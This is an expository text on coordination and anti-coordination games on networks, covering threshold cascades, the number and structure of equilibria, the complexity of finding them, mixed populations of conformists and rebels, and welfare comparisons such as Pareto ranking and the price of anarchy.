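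The calculation is the same whether thresholds are set as a share of friends or as a number of friends. Langtry and colleagues show that if each player's threshold is q times their number of friends, the largest q-cohesive group is the 1-core of the rescaled network. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (2025) extends cohesiveness to populations that include anti-coordinating players, and gives conditions under which a group of coordinating players can bring all its members to the same action.

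In a large random network, Watts found a condition under which a single adopter can set off a cascade when nobody would act alone. If everyone has d friends, the condition is

(d − 1) × F(1/d) > 1,

where F(1/d) is the share of people for whom one active friend is enough. Each new adopter has d − 1 other friends, and the left side is the average number of them who follow at once. With four friends each, more than a third of people must be this easy to persuade. With ten friends each, more than a ninth is enough, although one friend is then only a tenth of a person's friends and fewer people may have thresholds that low.

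### How many equilibria?

If ten people form five separate pairs, and each person joins if their partner does, every pair can be in or out regardless of the others. That gives 2⁵ = 32 equilibria, and n people in pairs have 2^(n/2). With a hundred people this is more than a thousand trillion. Adding weak ties between the pairs leaves the equilibria unchanged as long as each person's partner outweighs all their other friends together and each person joins when friends who make up at least half the total weight join.

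A crowd in which everyone watches everyone else allows far fewer equilibria, even if thresholds differ. *From Observable Behaviors to Structures of Interaction* (Rodríguez Barraquer, 2013) shows that if nobody is ever indifferent, the equilibria of such a crowd must be nested. Suppose equilibrium B has at least as many members as equilibrium A. Anyone who acts in A but not in B would see more people acting in B, and so would want to act there too. Two equilibria also can't differ by just one person, since that person would see the same others acting in both but choose differently. Ten people can therefore have at most six equilibria, with 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 members.

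Pairs do not give the maximum number of equilibria if people can respond to exactly who joins. Twenty people, numbered 1 to 20, can form 184,756 different groups of ten. Dividing the sum of each group's numbers by 20 leaves one of only 20 possible remainders, so at least 9,238 groups have the same remainder. Suppose each person joins if, in at least one of these groups that includes them, all nine other members have joined.

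Every group on the list is then an equilibrium. Its members are content, and an outsider would join only if replacing one member with the outsider gave another listed group, which never happens because swapping one person for another changes the remainder. These twenty people have at least 9,238 equilibria, compared with 1,024 for ten pairs. If nobody is indifferent, at most half of all possible groups can be equilibria, because two groups that differ only in whether person 1 belongs can't both be.

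These examples are contrived, so they don't show how many equilibria a typical network has. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) studies large random networks in which each player's threshold is a share of their neighbours, and these shares are drawn from a normal distribution. It uses the cavity method, which physicists developed for disordered materials, to estimate how many equilibria there are at each level of participation. In many of these networks, the number of equilibria with low or medium participation grows exponentially with the number of players. These equilibria can exist alongside full participation, and players who follow their best responses can get stuck in them. Changing how much thresholds vary can also abruptly reorganise the whole set of equilibria.

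The cavity method is not rigorous. It assumes that the network looks like a tree around each person, with few short loops, whereas real friendship networks contain many triangles. Dall'Asta expects most of the results to hold qualitatively in other networks. When people respond only to their neighbours, there can be an enormous number of equilibria even if Granovetter's diagram shows only a few crossings.

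### Which groups can be the equilibria?

Rodríguez Barraquer also asked what can be inferred about a game from a set of its observed equilibria. In his example, a teacher has a class of twenty-five nine-year-olds who are sometimes calm and sometimes lively, and who excite one another. The teacher treats each pattern of behaviour as an equilibrium of the same game and wants to know who influences whom.

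If Ann is lively in one pattern, she must also be lively in any pattern that includes all the other children who were lively in the first, because the children who made her lively are all lively again. Rodríguez Barraquer calls this the sparseness condition. He proved that when nobody is ever indifferent, any lattice of groups that meets this condition is the complete set of equilibria of some two-action game of complements.

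His proof first makes each player act whenever all the other members of a desired equilibrium that includes that player act. This can also create unwanted equilibria. Suppose the desired equilibria are nobody, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and all of 1 to 6. Players 5 and 6 then each wait for the other, so {1, 2, 3, 4} is also an equilibrium. The proof removes it by making 5 and 6 act as soon as the first four do. It removes every unwanted equilibrium in the same way, by bringing in the missing members of the smallest desired equilibrium that contains it.

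Weighted thresholds allow fewer possibilities. Rodríguez Barraquer gives a game with nine players in which player 1 acts alongside {2, 3, 4, 5} in one equilibrium and alongside {6, 7, 8, 9} in another, but stays out when {2, 3, 6, 7} act and when {4, 5, 8, 9} act. No set of weights can produce this. The first two groups together contain each of players 2 to 9 once, so the total weight of these eight players must be at least twice player 1's threshold. The other two groups split the same eight players, so their total weight must also be less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

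This kind of contradiction is the only obstacle to a weighted threshold. Taylor and Zwicker's 1992 theorem on weighted voting implies that a player's rule has a weighted threshold if and only if exchanging members within a list of groups that make the player act can never turn them all into groups that don't. Rodríguez Barraquer uses this to derive a test for whether a collection of groups can be among the equilibria of a threshold game. The collection must meet the sparseness condition, and every player's rule must pass Taylor and Zwicker's test in the smallest game of complements that has those equilibria.

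He also counted the possible sets of equilibria for fifteen players, ignoring the players' names and requiring that nobody acting and everybody acting both be equilibria. There are 377 if everyone watches everyone else with equal weight, and at least 4,297 if the weights can vary.

### How hard are equilibria to find?

With two actions, the largest and smallest equilibria are easy to find even in a big network, because peeling takes at most n rounds for n players. There is only one equilibrium exactly when peeling from both ends gives the same result.

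Listing all the equilibria can take exponential time, if only because there may be exponentially many. Forty people in twenty pairs have more than a million equilibria. Echenique's 2007 algorithm finds every pure equilibrium of a finite game of complements. It starts from the smallest equilibrium, forces one player to take a higher action and lets the others respond upwards. It then checks whether the result is an equilibrium of the original game, and continues upwards from there either way.

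When everyone in the drawing needs two friends, forcing A to join attracts nobody, and A alone is not an equilibrium. Forcing B as well brings in C and D, and all four are content, so the algorithm has found an equilibrium. In *The Structure of the Lattices of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria* (2012), Rodríguez Barraquer called this the most efficient algorithm available for the task. In *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices* (2021), Olszewski describes an alternative that also finds the two-step best-response cycles, but it works only for two players.

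Finding even one equilibrium is harder when each player has many ordered actions, such as prices in cents. It means finding one of the fixed points that Tarski's theorem guarantees. If each player has N actions, starting with everyone at the lowest action and moving up still works, but it can take about N steps per player, or four million steps for four players with a million prices each.

Binary search is usually much faster. It fixes one player's price at the middle of the scale and finds prices for the others that are in equilibrium given that price. If the first player would then like to charge more, there is an equilibrium with that player's price in the upper half, and if less, in the lower half. Each step halves the range, so finding the first player's price takes about log₂ N steps. Each step requires a complete search of the same kind over the other players' prices, so the total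 is about (log₂ N)ⁿ queries, where one query returns everyone's best response to one combination of actions. For the four players this is about 20⁴, or 160,000. A method from 2026 needs only on the order of (log₂ N)², or 400, for up to four players. These figures ignore constant factors.

Writing down a price takes only about log N binary digits, so *The Mystery Deepens* (2026) counts an algorithm as polynomial if its number of queries grows no faster than a power of n and log N. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, proved that no algorithm limited to such queries can achieve this. For three or more players, they showed that the number of queries needed is, up to constant factors,

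- at least (log N)^(½⌈log n⌉), and
- at most 5ⁿ (log N)^⌈log n⌉,

where ⌈log n⌉ is log n rounded up to a whole number. With sixteen players, the power of log N is therefore between 2 and 4, whereas the best earlier general method had a power of 6. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds*, also proved that no single power is enough for every number of players.

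Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, proved that no algorithm can find a Tarski fixed point in polynomial time if any one of several cryptographic assumptions holds. This is true even for algorithms that can read the rule for computing best responses, instead of only querying its results. The strongest assumptions give a lower bound on running time that matches the lower bound on queries.

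These bounds apply to finding any equilibrium. Finding the largest or smallest one is harder when players have many actions. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami et al., 2019) shows that finding either can require about N steps per player, where N is the number of actions, if an algorithm can only query the rule. The problem is NP-hard even if the algorithm can read the rule. With two actions, step-by-step search is fast because N is only 2.

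## What changes when players act only if few others do?

In the crowding version, each of the ten players joins if at most four others do. The equilibria are the outcomes in which exactly five players join. With six or more members, each member wants to leave, and with four or fewer, each outsider wants to join. There are 252 ways to choose five players out of ten, so the game has 252 equilibria.

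In the joining version, either nobody joins or everybody does, so knowing how many people join is enough to know who they are. In the crowding version, five people join, but the payoffs don't determine which five.

Differences in tolerance can determine who goes. Suppose one of the ten people will tolerate no others on the beach, the next will tolerate one, and so on up to nine. In the only equilibrium, the five most tolerant people go, and each sees four others. The other five stay home because each would find five people there, and none of them will tolerate more than four.

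When each player responds to how many of all the others join, and nobody is indifferent, every equilibrium has the same number of members, even if thresholds differ. If one equilibrium had more members than another, someone would belong only to the larger one. That person would face no more fellow members in the smaller group than in the larger one, so they would want to join it too, and the smaller group would not be an equilibrium.

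### No equilibrium contains another

A similar argument shows that, on any network, no equilibrium can contain another. Suppose equilibrium B consisted of everyone in equilibrium A plus at least one more person, Ann. Ann joins in B, where she faces at least as many participants as in A. She would therefore want to join in A too, but she stays out, which is a contradiction.

The argument fails if people can be indifferent. If an empty beach is worth 4 instead of 4.5, a fifth bather is indifferent about coming. Then any group of four is an equilibrium, and so is any group of five.

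In *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set*, Roy and Sabarwal (2007) proved a general version for actions with any number of levels. One profile is above another if at least one player's action is higher and nobody's is lower. They assume that when one profile is above another, no joint best response to the higher profile is equal to or above any joint best response to the lower one. It follows that no equilibrium is above another. They assume that the set of profiles is convex only to guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

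Read strictly, the condition excludes the crowding version, because all ten people want to join whether nobody or one person has joined. The conclusion still holds for that version, because the argument about Ann requires only that nobody is indifferent and that nobody becomes keener to join as more of the others join.

The condition also allows some complementarity. In one of Roy and Sabarwal's examples, three people work on a project for a shared reward. Two of them could finish it alone, and the third can only help. The helper works harder when the other two increase their effort from a low level, but less hard when they increase it from a high level. For one choice of costs there are three equilibria, in which the two main workers each put in 0.906, 0.996 or 1 and the helper puts in 0.747, 0.695 or 0.694 respectively. Equilibria with more effort from the main workers have less from the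 helper, so no two are ordered.

There is therefore no largest or smallest equilibrium for the methods used under complements to find, unless the game has only one equilibrium. If all ten people start on the beach and respond simultaneously, they all leave and then all come back.

The ten players have identical payoffs, but they never all make the same choice in a pure equilibrium, because neither everyone joining nor no one joining is an equilibrium. More generally, when identical players choose from a single scale, any two symmetric profiles are ordered, so under Roy and Sabarwal's condition at most one symmetric profile can be an equilibrium. If players can randomise, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each joins with probability one half, but exactly five players then join only about a quarter of the time.

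Two-player games are an exception, because reversing the order of one player's actions turns substitutes into complements. Suppose Ann and Ben each buy a lawnmower only if the other does not. Exactly one of them buys in each of the two equilibria, and neither equilibrium is larger than the other. If we instead rank not buying as Ben's higher action, each player's higher action becomes more attractive when the other takes their higher action, and the equilibrium in which Ann buys is the largest.

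On a network, the same trick works whenever we can divide the players into two groups with links only between the groups. We then reverse the order of actions for one group. This works for four people in a ring but not for three in a triangle.

### One contributor is enough

In the best-shot game, each player contributes only if no neighbour does. For example, a person might buy a book only if no friend has a copy to lend. In equilibrium, two friends can't both buy the book, because either could borrow from the other. Everyone who doesn't buy it must have a friend who does, because otherwise they would buy a copy.

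A set of players with no links between them is an independent set, and it is maximal if nobody can be added without creating a link inside it. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2009), in *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*, explain that the equilibria of the best-shot game are exactly the maximal independent sets. It is easy to find one by going through the players in any order and letting each one buy unless a neighbour already has.

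The ten-person network drawn earlier has twenty such equilibria. In one, D, F and I buy, and in another, A, E, G and J do. In every equilibrium, exactly one of A, B, C and D buys, because they are all friends with each other and A, B and C have no other friends to borrow from. Eleven of the equilibria have three buyers and nine have four. The same network had just four equilibria when everyone joined only if two friends did.

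The number of contributors can vary widely. In a star, where everyone else is linked only to the person in the centre, either that person buys or all the others do. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2010, *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game*) counted the equilibria of a random network in which each of twenty players has four links.

| Contributors | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
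| Equilibria | 2 | 25 | 58 | 42 | 1 |

Another network has the same size and average number of links, but a few players have many more links than the rest. It has only 48 equilibria, but their number of contributors ranges from 4 to 12. Finding an equilibrium with the fewest or the most contributors is NP-hard. Moon and Moser proved in 1965 that a network of n players has at most 3^(n/3) maximal independent sets. A network of separate triangles reaches this maximum because any one of the three players in each triangle can be the contributor.

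Changes also spread less far than under complements, where one person's choice can set off a cascade through the whole network. Dall'Asta and colleagues proved that if one more player is made to contribute in an equilibrium, only players within two links of that player change their actions through best responses. The new contributor's neighbours stop contributing. Some of their neighbours then have no contributing neighbour, so they start contributing. Because the players who start have no contributing neighbours, nobody else needs to stop.

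### One function for all the players

A potential function gives a single proof that pure equilibria exist for both coordinating and anti-coordinating players, as long as all the players are of the same type. Let x_i be 1 if player i acts and 0 otherwise. Let G_ij be the weight of player j's action for player i, and let k_i be player i's threshold. A coordinating player's gain from acting is then

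Σ_j G_ij x_j − k_i.

Suppose that links are symmetric, so that G_ij = G_ji, and that nobody counts their own action. Define

P(x) = ½ Σ_i Σ_j G_ij x_i x_j − Σ_i k_i x_i.

The double sum counts every link between two active players twice, and the ½ corrects for this. P is therefore the total weight of the links between active players, minus the sum of their thresholds. When player i starts acting, P changes by the weight of i's links to active players minus k_i, which is exactly i's gain from acting. When i stops, i's payoff and P both change by the opposite amount. Every profitable switch by a single player therefore raises P.

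With finitely many players there are finitely many profiles, so P is highest at one of them. That profile is a pure equilibrium, because any profitable switch would raise P further. An anti-coordinating player's gain from acting is k_i − Σ_j G_ij x_j, the negative of the expression above. For these players, every profitable switch therefore raises −P, so the profile where P is lowest is an equilibrium. *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* gives P and −P for a group in which everyone watches everyone else, and shows that they work even if all the thresholds differ.

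The two versions of the ten-player game have the same P. A group of k members forms k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each member has a threshold of 4.5, so P = k(k − 1)/2 − 4.5k.

| Members (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | −4.5 | −8 | −10.5 | −12 | −12.5 | −12 | −10.5 | −8 | −4.5 | 0 |

Players in the joining version move uphill and can stop at either end, while those in the crowding version move downhill and stop at five. Dall'Asta notes that for coordination on networks, the pure equilibria are the local maxima of the potential, where no single player's switch raises it. An equilibrium therefore doesn't have to be the highest point overall.

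The best-shot game fits this scheme with links of weight 1 and thresholds of ½. *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs* (2022) proves that a pure equilibrium exists on any network if players contribute when at most one neighbour does. This also follows from −P with thresholds of 1½. The scheme also covers committed players, whose thresholds are so high or so low that other players' actions never change theirs.

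Without symmetric links, anti-coordinating players may have no pure equilibrium. Suppose Ann wants to go to the gym exactly when Ben does not go, Ben when Cleo does not, and Cleo when Ann does not. If Ann goes, Cleo stays away and Ben goes, so Ann should have stayed away. If Ann stays away, Cleo goes and Ben stays away, so Ann should have gone. Coordinating players always have a pure equilibrium, even with one-sided links, because the proof by repeated removal does not use symmetry.

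### One of each type

Now suppose Ann is a coordinating player who wants to go to a party only if Ben goes, and Ben is an anti-coordinating player who wants to go only if Ann does not. If neither is going, Ben decides to go. Ann then decides to go too, which makes Ben change his mind, and then Ann changes hers. They are back where they started. In each of the four combinations of choices, one of them wants to switch.

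This is matching pennies. It can't have a potential function, because the function would have to rise at each of the four steps of the best-response cycle and still return to its original value. In the version in *Anti-conformism in the threshold model of collective behavior* (Grabisch and Li, 2019), each player switches actions when the other's probability of acting crosses q, which is the same for both players. The only equilibrium is for each to act with probability q.

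Larger groups can include both types and still have pure equilibria. Suppose some of the ten people join if at least five others do, and the rest join if at most four others do.

| Coordinating players | 0 | 1 to 5 | 6 to 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibria | 252 | none | 2 | 2 |

With six coordinating players, all six can join while the other four stay out, since each member then sees five others, or the four anti-coordinating players can join while the six stay out. With five coordinating players, neither arrangement works. If the five coordinating players join, each sees only four others and wants to leave. If the five anti-coordinating players join instead, the coordinating players see five people and want to join them.

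Replacing one of ten anti-coordinating players with a coordinating player removes all 252 equilibria. Whenever five players have joined, the coordinating player wants to switch, because four others have joined if this player has, and five if not. Replacing one of ten coordinating players with an anti-coordinating player still leaves two equilibria.

The equilibria vanish so abruptly partly because each type has a single threshold. *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* shows that a very large population always has an equilibrium if thresholds vary smoothly within each type. The share who want to act then changes continuously with the share who are acting, so the two must be equal somewhere. For finite groups, the paper gives an exact test for equilibrium. For each possible number of participants from 0 to n, the test determines who must act, who must not and who may do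 either, then checks whether exactly that many players can act.

On a network, the total number of participants does not determine each player's best response, because players have different neighbours. Cao and Yang proved in 2014 that deciding whether a mixed population on an arbitrary network has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard. The problem is easier on a tree, which is a network with no loops. *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* gives a fast method for trees that starts from the ends and works inward. Each player passes a neighbour a short table listing the actions the player could take in equilibrium for each of the neighbour's two actions.

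### When can mixed populations settle?

An equilibrium can arise when the coordinating players support each other. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games*, assume that everyone's choice switches when a share r of their neighbours act. If every coordinating player has at least a share r of their links with other coordinating players, there is an equilibrium in which all the coordinating players act. Acting is then a best response for them whatever the others do, so we can treat them as committed. The remaining players are all anti-coordinating, and −P guarantees that they have an equilibrium among themselves.

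This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of the paper's examples, a game with five coordinating players and one anti-coordinating player has two equilibria. Removing a link between two coordinating players violates the condition, but the game still has two equilibria, though different ones. Removing a second link leaves no equilibria.

Cao and colleagues let every player have a different payoff matrix. They begin with the reduction described earlier, which adds committed neighbours until every threshold is one half. This leaves three kinds of player: conformists, who follow the majority of their neighbours; rebels, who go against it; and committed players.

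The reduction preserves both the equilibria and the path of best responses when players revise one at a time. Results about conformists and rebels therefore carry over to any mixture of thresholds. Cao and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists if any one of these conditions holds:

- No conformist has a link to a rebel.
- For one of the two actions, every conformist has at least half of their neighbours among other conformists and players committed to that action.
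- We can assign an action to each rebel so that at least half of each rebel's neighbours are rebels or committed players who take the opposite action.

Under the first condition, the game splits into a part with conformists and a part with rebels, each with its own potential. Under the second, all the conformists can take the chosen action, and the rebels then settle among themselves. Under the third, the rebels keep their assigned actions and the conformists settle. The first two conditions also work with more than two actions.

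### When no equilibrium exists

Mixed populations on large random networks rarely meet such conditions. Cao and colleagues randomly place fixed proportions of conformists, rebels and players committed to each action on a network with random links. If the average number of friends stays fixed as the population grows, the probability that a pure equilibrium exists tends to zero.

The proof uses a small group that can never settle. A rebel has three friends: a player committed to acting, a player committed to not acting, and a conformist with no other friends. The committed players cancel out, so the rebel does the opposite of the conformist, who copies the rebel. The rebel and the conformist are therefore playing matching pennies, and nobody else can affect the outcome. A large enough random network almost certainly contains at least one such group. A conformist and a rebel whose only friends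 are each other can never settle either.

A single restless pair rules out an equilibrium for the whole population, even if everyone else has settled, so we can't tell from the theorem how many people keep switching. The restless groups in the proof can also be extremely rare. With equal proportions of the four kinds of player and an average of four friends, we would expect the four-player group only in networks of thousands of people. With an average of sixteen friends, the network would need more people than there are on Earth.

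Yet in simulations where players had an average of 4, 8 or 16 friends, Cao and colleagues estimated that the chance of an equilibrium was close to zero with 800 players. They let players revise one at a time from three random starting points and counted how often play settled. This suggests that best responses seldom reach an equilibrium in such networks, but some of the networks may have had one that the simulations missed. Arditti and colleagues give an example with nine coordinating players and one anti-coordinating player that has two equilibria, but best responses from some starting points can never reach either.

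To predict what happens when there is no equilibrium, Cao and colleagues track only two numbers, the share of conformists and the share of rebels who take a given action. They assume that every player has the average mix of friends for their type. This gives a pair of differential equations whose behaviour depends on three counts of links: K_CC between conformists, K_RR between rebels, and K_CR between a conformist and a rebel.

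If K_CR is less than 2√(K_CC K_RR), the equations have stable states in which all the conformists take the same action. If K_CR is greater, and the equations also have a resting point at which both types are split between the two actions, the outcome depends on which type is more likely to have friends of its own type. If rebels are, the shares of each type that act can settle at that point. If conformists are, the shares cycle. As more conformists act, rebels stop, until so few people are acting that the conformists stop too and the rebels start again.

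If people made friends without regard to type, K_CR would roughly equal 2√(K_CC K_RR). A mild preference for friends of one's own type therefore pushes the population towards settling, while a mild preference for the other type makes lasting swings possible. In simulations with 1,000 players, the equations predicted the general course of play well. The errors grew when thresholds varied more and when the population was near the boundary between two kinds of behaviour.

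When all players revise at once, a mix of coordinating and anti-coordinating players can produce a longer cycle than either type could alone, even with only four players. In an example from Grabisch and Li, two players of each type alternate around a ring. Starting with nobody active, the anti-coordinating pair acts first and the coordinating pair then joins them. The anti-coordinating pair stops next, followed by the coordinating pair, so after four rounds nobody is active again.

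Cao and colleagues also study players who see each friend's action only some of the time and respond to what they see. An equilibrium must survive every possible sample, including a single friend, so each coordinating player must match all of their friends and each anti-coordinating player must differ from all of theirs. This is impossible if any coordinating player has an anti-coordinating friend. In a connected network with all three kinds of player, there is at most one such equilibrium, and if one exists, play reaches it from any starting point. Otherwise, individuals keep switching, but the long-run frequency of each pattern of play does not depend on where they started.

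Finally, Cao and colleagues tried their method on friendship networks from thirteen schools. Students had reported whom they liked and disliked and answered questions about how much they cared for others. Cao and colleagues used these answers to set the payoffs in a simulated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff but raises the other player's. The simulated students also want to match their friends and differ from their enemies. Only three of the schools had both conformists and rebels, and all three had pure equilibria, unlike most of the large random networks. Replacing the students' varied thresholds with one half changed the predicted cooperation rate by less than 5%, and using the two equations instead of the network changed it by less than a further 1%. In all three schools, the cooperators were roughly the conformists and the students committed to cooperating.

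## How do the equilibria differ in welfare?

In the joining version, each of the ten players gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 if all of them join and 0 if none do, so everyone prefers the equilibrium in which all join. This ranking reverses if each player who joins also lowers every other player's payoff by 2, whether or not those others join, as buying weapons might in an arms race. With m others joining, a player then gets m − 4.5 − 2m from joining and −2m from staying out. The difference is still m − 4.5, so best responses don't change, and the equilibria are still that all join or none do. But each player now gets 4.5 − 18 = −13.5 if all join, rather than 0 if none do, so everyone prefers the equilibrium in which nobody joins.

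Best responses determine the equilibria but not which of them is best. If we add to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on what the others do, the player's best response stays the same, because the player gets that amount from either action. If nobody is ever indifferent, such additions can make any equilibrium the best one for everybody, for example by giving each player a large bonus whenever all the others play their actions in that equilibrium.

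Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, distinguish spillovers from strategic complementarity. A spillover is the effect of one player's action on another's payoff, while strategic complementarity concerns its effect on the other's best choice. Each effect can be positive or negative, and all four combinations occur.

| | Others gain when a player acts | Others lose when a player acts |
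|---|---|---|
| **Complements** | Joining a messaging service | Buying weapons in an arms race |
| **Substitutes** | Buying a book that friends can borrow | Going to a small beach |

### Ranking the equilibria

Suppose a game has two equilibria, and every player's action in one is at least as high as in the other. If spillovers are positive, meaning that players never lose when others take higher actions, then nobody is worse off in the higher equilibrium.

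To prove this, start from the lower equilibrium and let everyone except Ann switch to their actions in the higher one. Ann is no worse off, because spillovers are positive. Then let Ann switch too. She is again no worse off, because her new action is a best response to what the others are now doing. The same argument works for every player. If spillovers are negative, it works from the higher equilibrium to the lower.

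Under strategic complements, the largest equilibrium is above all the others, so it is the best one for everyone if spillovers are positive. The smallest is best if they are negative. Cooper and John proved this for identical players who all choose the same level of effort. Milgrom and Roberts proved it for games of complements in general, under a weaker condition. With two actions, it is enough for positive spillovers that people who stay out never lose when others join. People who have joined then can't lose either, because their gain from joining never falls as more people join. For negative spillovers, it is enough that people who have joined never benefit when others join.

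The ten people who need 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 others have one equilibrium with three members and another with eight. In the smaller one, the three members get 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. In the larger one, the same three get 7.5, 6.5 and 5.5, and the five new members get between 0.5 and 2.5. The last two people get 0 in both. The total rises from 4.5 to 29 and nobody loses, so the larger equilibrium Pareto-dominates the smaller one.

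The theorem ranks two equilibria only if one contains the other. In the network drawn earlier, where each person needs two friends, A to D prefer the equilibrium in which only they join, and F to H prefer the one in which only they do. But nobody in either group does worse when everyone from A to H joins. Under substitutes, if nobody is indifferent, no equilibrium contains another, so the theorem ranks none of them.

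Players can also disagree about whether the largest or smallest equilibrium is better. Suppose four of the ten players lose 2 for each other player who joins, and the other six lose nothing. Each player still joins if at least five others do. If everyone joins, the six get 4.5 each and the four get −13.5 each. Milgrom and Roberts showed that when spillovers are positive for one group and negative for the rest, the largest equilibrium is the best for the first group and the worst for everyone else, and the reverse is true of the smallest. In one of their examples, the adoption of a new technology, people whom the old technology served badly prefer the equilibrium with the most adopters, and people whom it served well prefer the one with the fewest.

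### When even the best equilibrium is inefficient

The best equilibrium may still be worse than an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. When eight of the ten people with different thresholds join, the total payoff is 29, but if all ten joined it would be 45. Only the person who needs ten others would lose, and only by 0.5. By joining, that person would give the other nine 1 each, but doesn't take this into account when deciding.

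The loss can be much larger. Suppose each player who joins also gives 1 to every other player, and the cost of joining is 9.5. If m others join, a player gets 2m − 9.5 by joining and m by staying out. The gain from joining is m − 9.5, which is negative even when all nine others join, so nobody joins in the only equilibrium, and everyone gets 0. If all ten joined, each would get 18 − 9.5 = 8.5, or 85 in total.

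This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. Schelling described such games by the size of the smallest group whose members do better by joining together than they would if nobody joined. Here that group has six people, who get 0.5 each, while the four outsiders get 6 each. He also pointed out that some prisoner's dilemmas would have two equilibria if they had more players. With an eleventh player, everyone joining becomes an equilibrium, because each member then has ten companions and would lose 0.5 by leaving.

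Schelling thought the important question was whether the better outcome would hold once people expected it. If it would, a group needs only a shared expectation of it or a coordinated switch to it. Otherwise, it needs coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's.

Equilibria are usually inefficient when players choose how much effort to make and spillovers are positive. At an equilibrium, a player who works slightly harder loses almost nothing, because their effort was already at the best level for them, but the others gain. Cooper and John use this to show that at any equilibrium, everyone would benefit if all worked slightly harder, unless effort is already at its maximum or the spillover is zero. With only two actions, players cannot change their effort slightly, so an equilibrium can more easily be efficient, as when all ten join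 at a cost of 4.5.

### Who gets a place on the beach?

In the crowding version, each of the five people on the beach gets 0.5, so the total in every equilibrium is 2.5. The best total is 7.5, with only three people on the beach.

| People on the beach | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 4.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 6 | 2.5 | −3 |

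A fourth bather gains 1.5 but lowers the payoff of each of the three already there by 1. A fifth gains 0.5 but lowers the others' payoffs by 4 in total. Both still go because the losses fall on other people.

Reducing the number of bathers from five to three makes three people better off by 2 each and two people worse off by 0.5 each. The group therefore has to decide who stays away. Schelling suggested three ways of sharing the benefit. With a lottery for the three places, each of the ten people can expect 0.75, compared with 0.25 if five places are allotted at random. If they take turns over ten days, each gets three days on the beach. Or the three bathers can pay 1.75 each, which gives the seven who stay away 0.75 each. None of these arrangements is self-enforcing. With three people on the beach, anyone else would get 1.5 by going, which is more than the 0.75 for staying away, so someone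 has to control access.

Without any arrangement, players can do even worse than in the pure equilibria. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, everyone tosses a coin and each player's expected payoff is 0. Better information doesn't necessarily help. In one of Schelling's examples, a radio announcer exaggerates the danger of driving after a blizzard. Many people stay at home, and those who drive are pleasantly surprised by the empty roads. If those at home had known, they would have driven too, until driving was no better than staying at home.

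### The prices of anarchy and stability

Computer scientists often summarise such losses with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the best attainable total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability is the best attainable total divided by the total in the best equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means nothing is lost. The ratios make sense only if the totals are positive. The table uses pure equilibria.

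| Game | Best total | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining, all costs 4.5 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Joining, different thresholds | 45 | 29 | 4.5 | 1.55 | 10 |
| Arms race | 0 | 0 | −135 | undefined | undefined |
| Joining gives others 1, cost 9.5 | 85 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Crowding | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |

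If the price of stability is 1 but the price of anarchy is high, getting people to the best equilibrium is enough to reach the social optimum. In the crowding version both are 3, so moving to a different equilibrium doesn't improve welfare.

These ratios depend on which payoff is set to zero. Adding 1 to every player's payoff in every outcome changes no incentives, but the price of anarchy falls from 3 to 17.5/12.5 = 1.4 in the crowding version and becomes 55/10 = 5.5 in the joining version with equal costs.

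The ratios also depend on whether one compares payoffs or costs. In the best-shot game on a star of ten people, either the person in the centre buys the book or the other nine do. As before, access to a copy is worth 1 and buying one costs 0.3. The worse equilibrium costs nine times as much as the better one, but the total payoffs are 7.3 and 9.7, so the price of anarchy in payoffs is only 1.33. The ratios are most natural for quantities with a clear zero, such as total travel time, where the worse total is the numerator.

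### Slumps

Cooper and John used spillovers and complementarity to explain how an economy could get stuck with low output. They defined a coordination failure as a situation in which everyone would gain if they all changed together, but nobody would gain by changing alone. Several economists had recently built very different-looking models of this kind, and Cooper and John showed that the models shared spillovers and complementarity.

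In Bryant's 1983 model, output depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Nobody gains by working harder than the others, so any common level of effort up to some limit is an equilibrium, and everyone prefers the equilibria with higher effort.

Peter Diamond's 1982 model is about finding someone to trade with. In Cooper and John's simplified version, each person can produce one good, and the cost varies from person to person. The good perishes unless its producer swaps it with another producer. Suppose a swapped good is worth 10, costs range from 0 to 10, and the chance of finding a partner equals the share of people who produce. If half of them produce, a good is worth 5 on average, so people produce only if their cost is below 5. There is an equilibrium where nobody produces, because a lone producer would find no partner, and another where everybody does. If costs cluster around a single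 peak inside the range, there is exactly one more equilibrium in between. Payoffs rise with the volume of trade.

In other models, firms are linked through demand. When one firm expands alone, the people who earn money from it spend much of that money on other firms' goods, so the firm may not find enough buyers for its extra output. If all firms expand together, they buy from one another. Cooper and John note that this problem can't arise in a market where everyone can sell as much as they like at the going price, so it requires something like imperfect competition or rigid prices.

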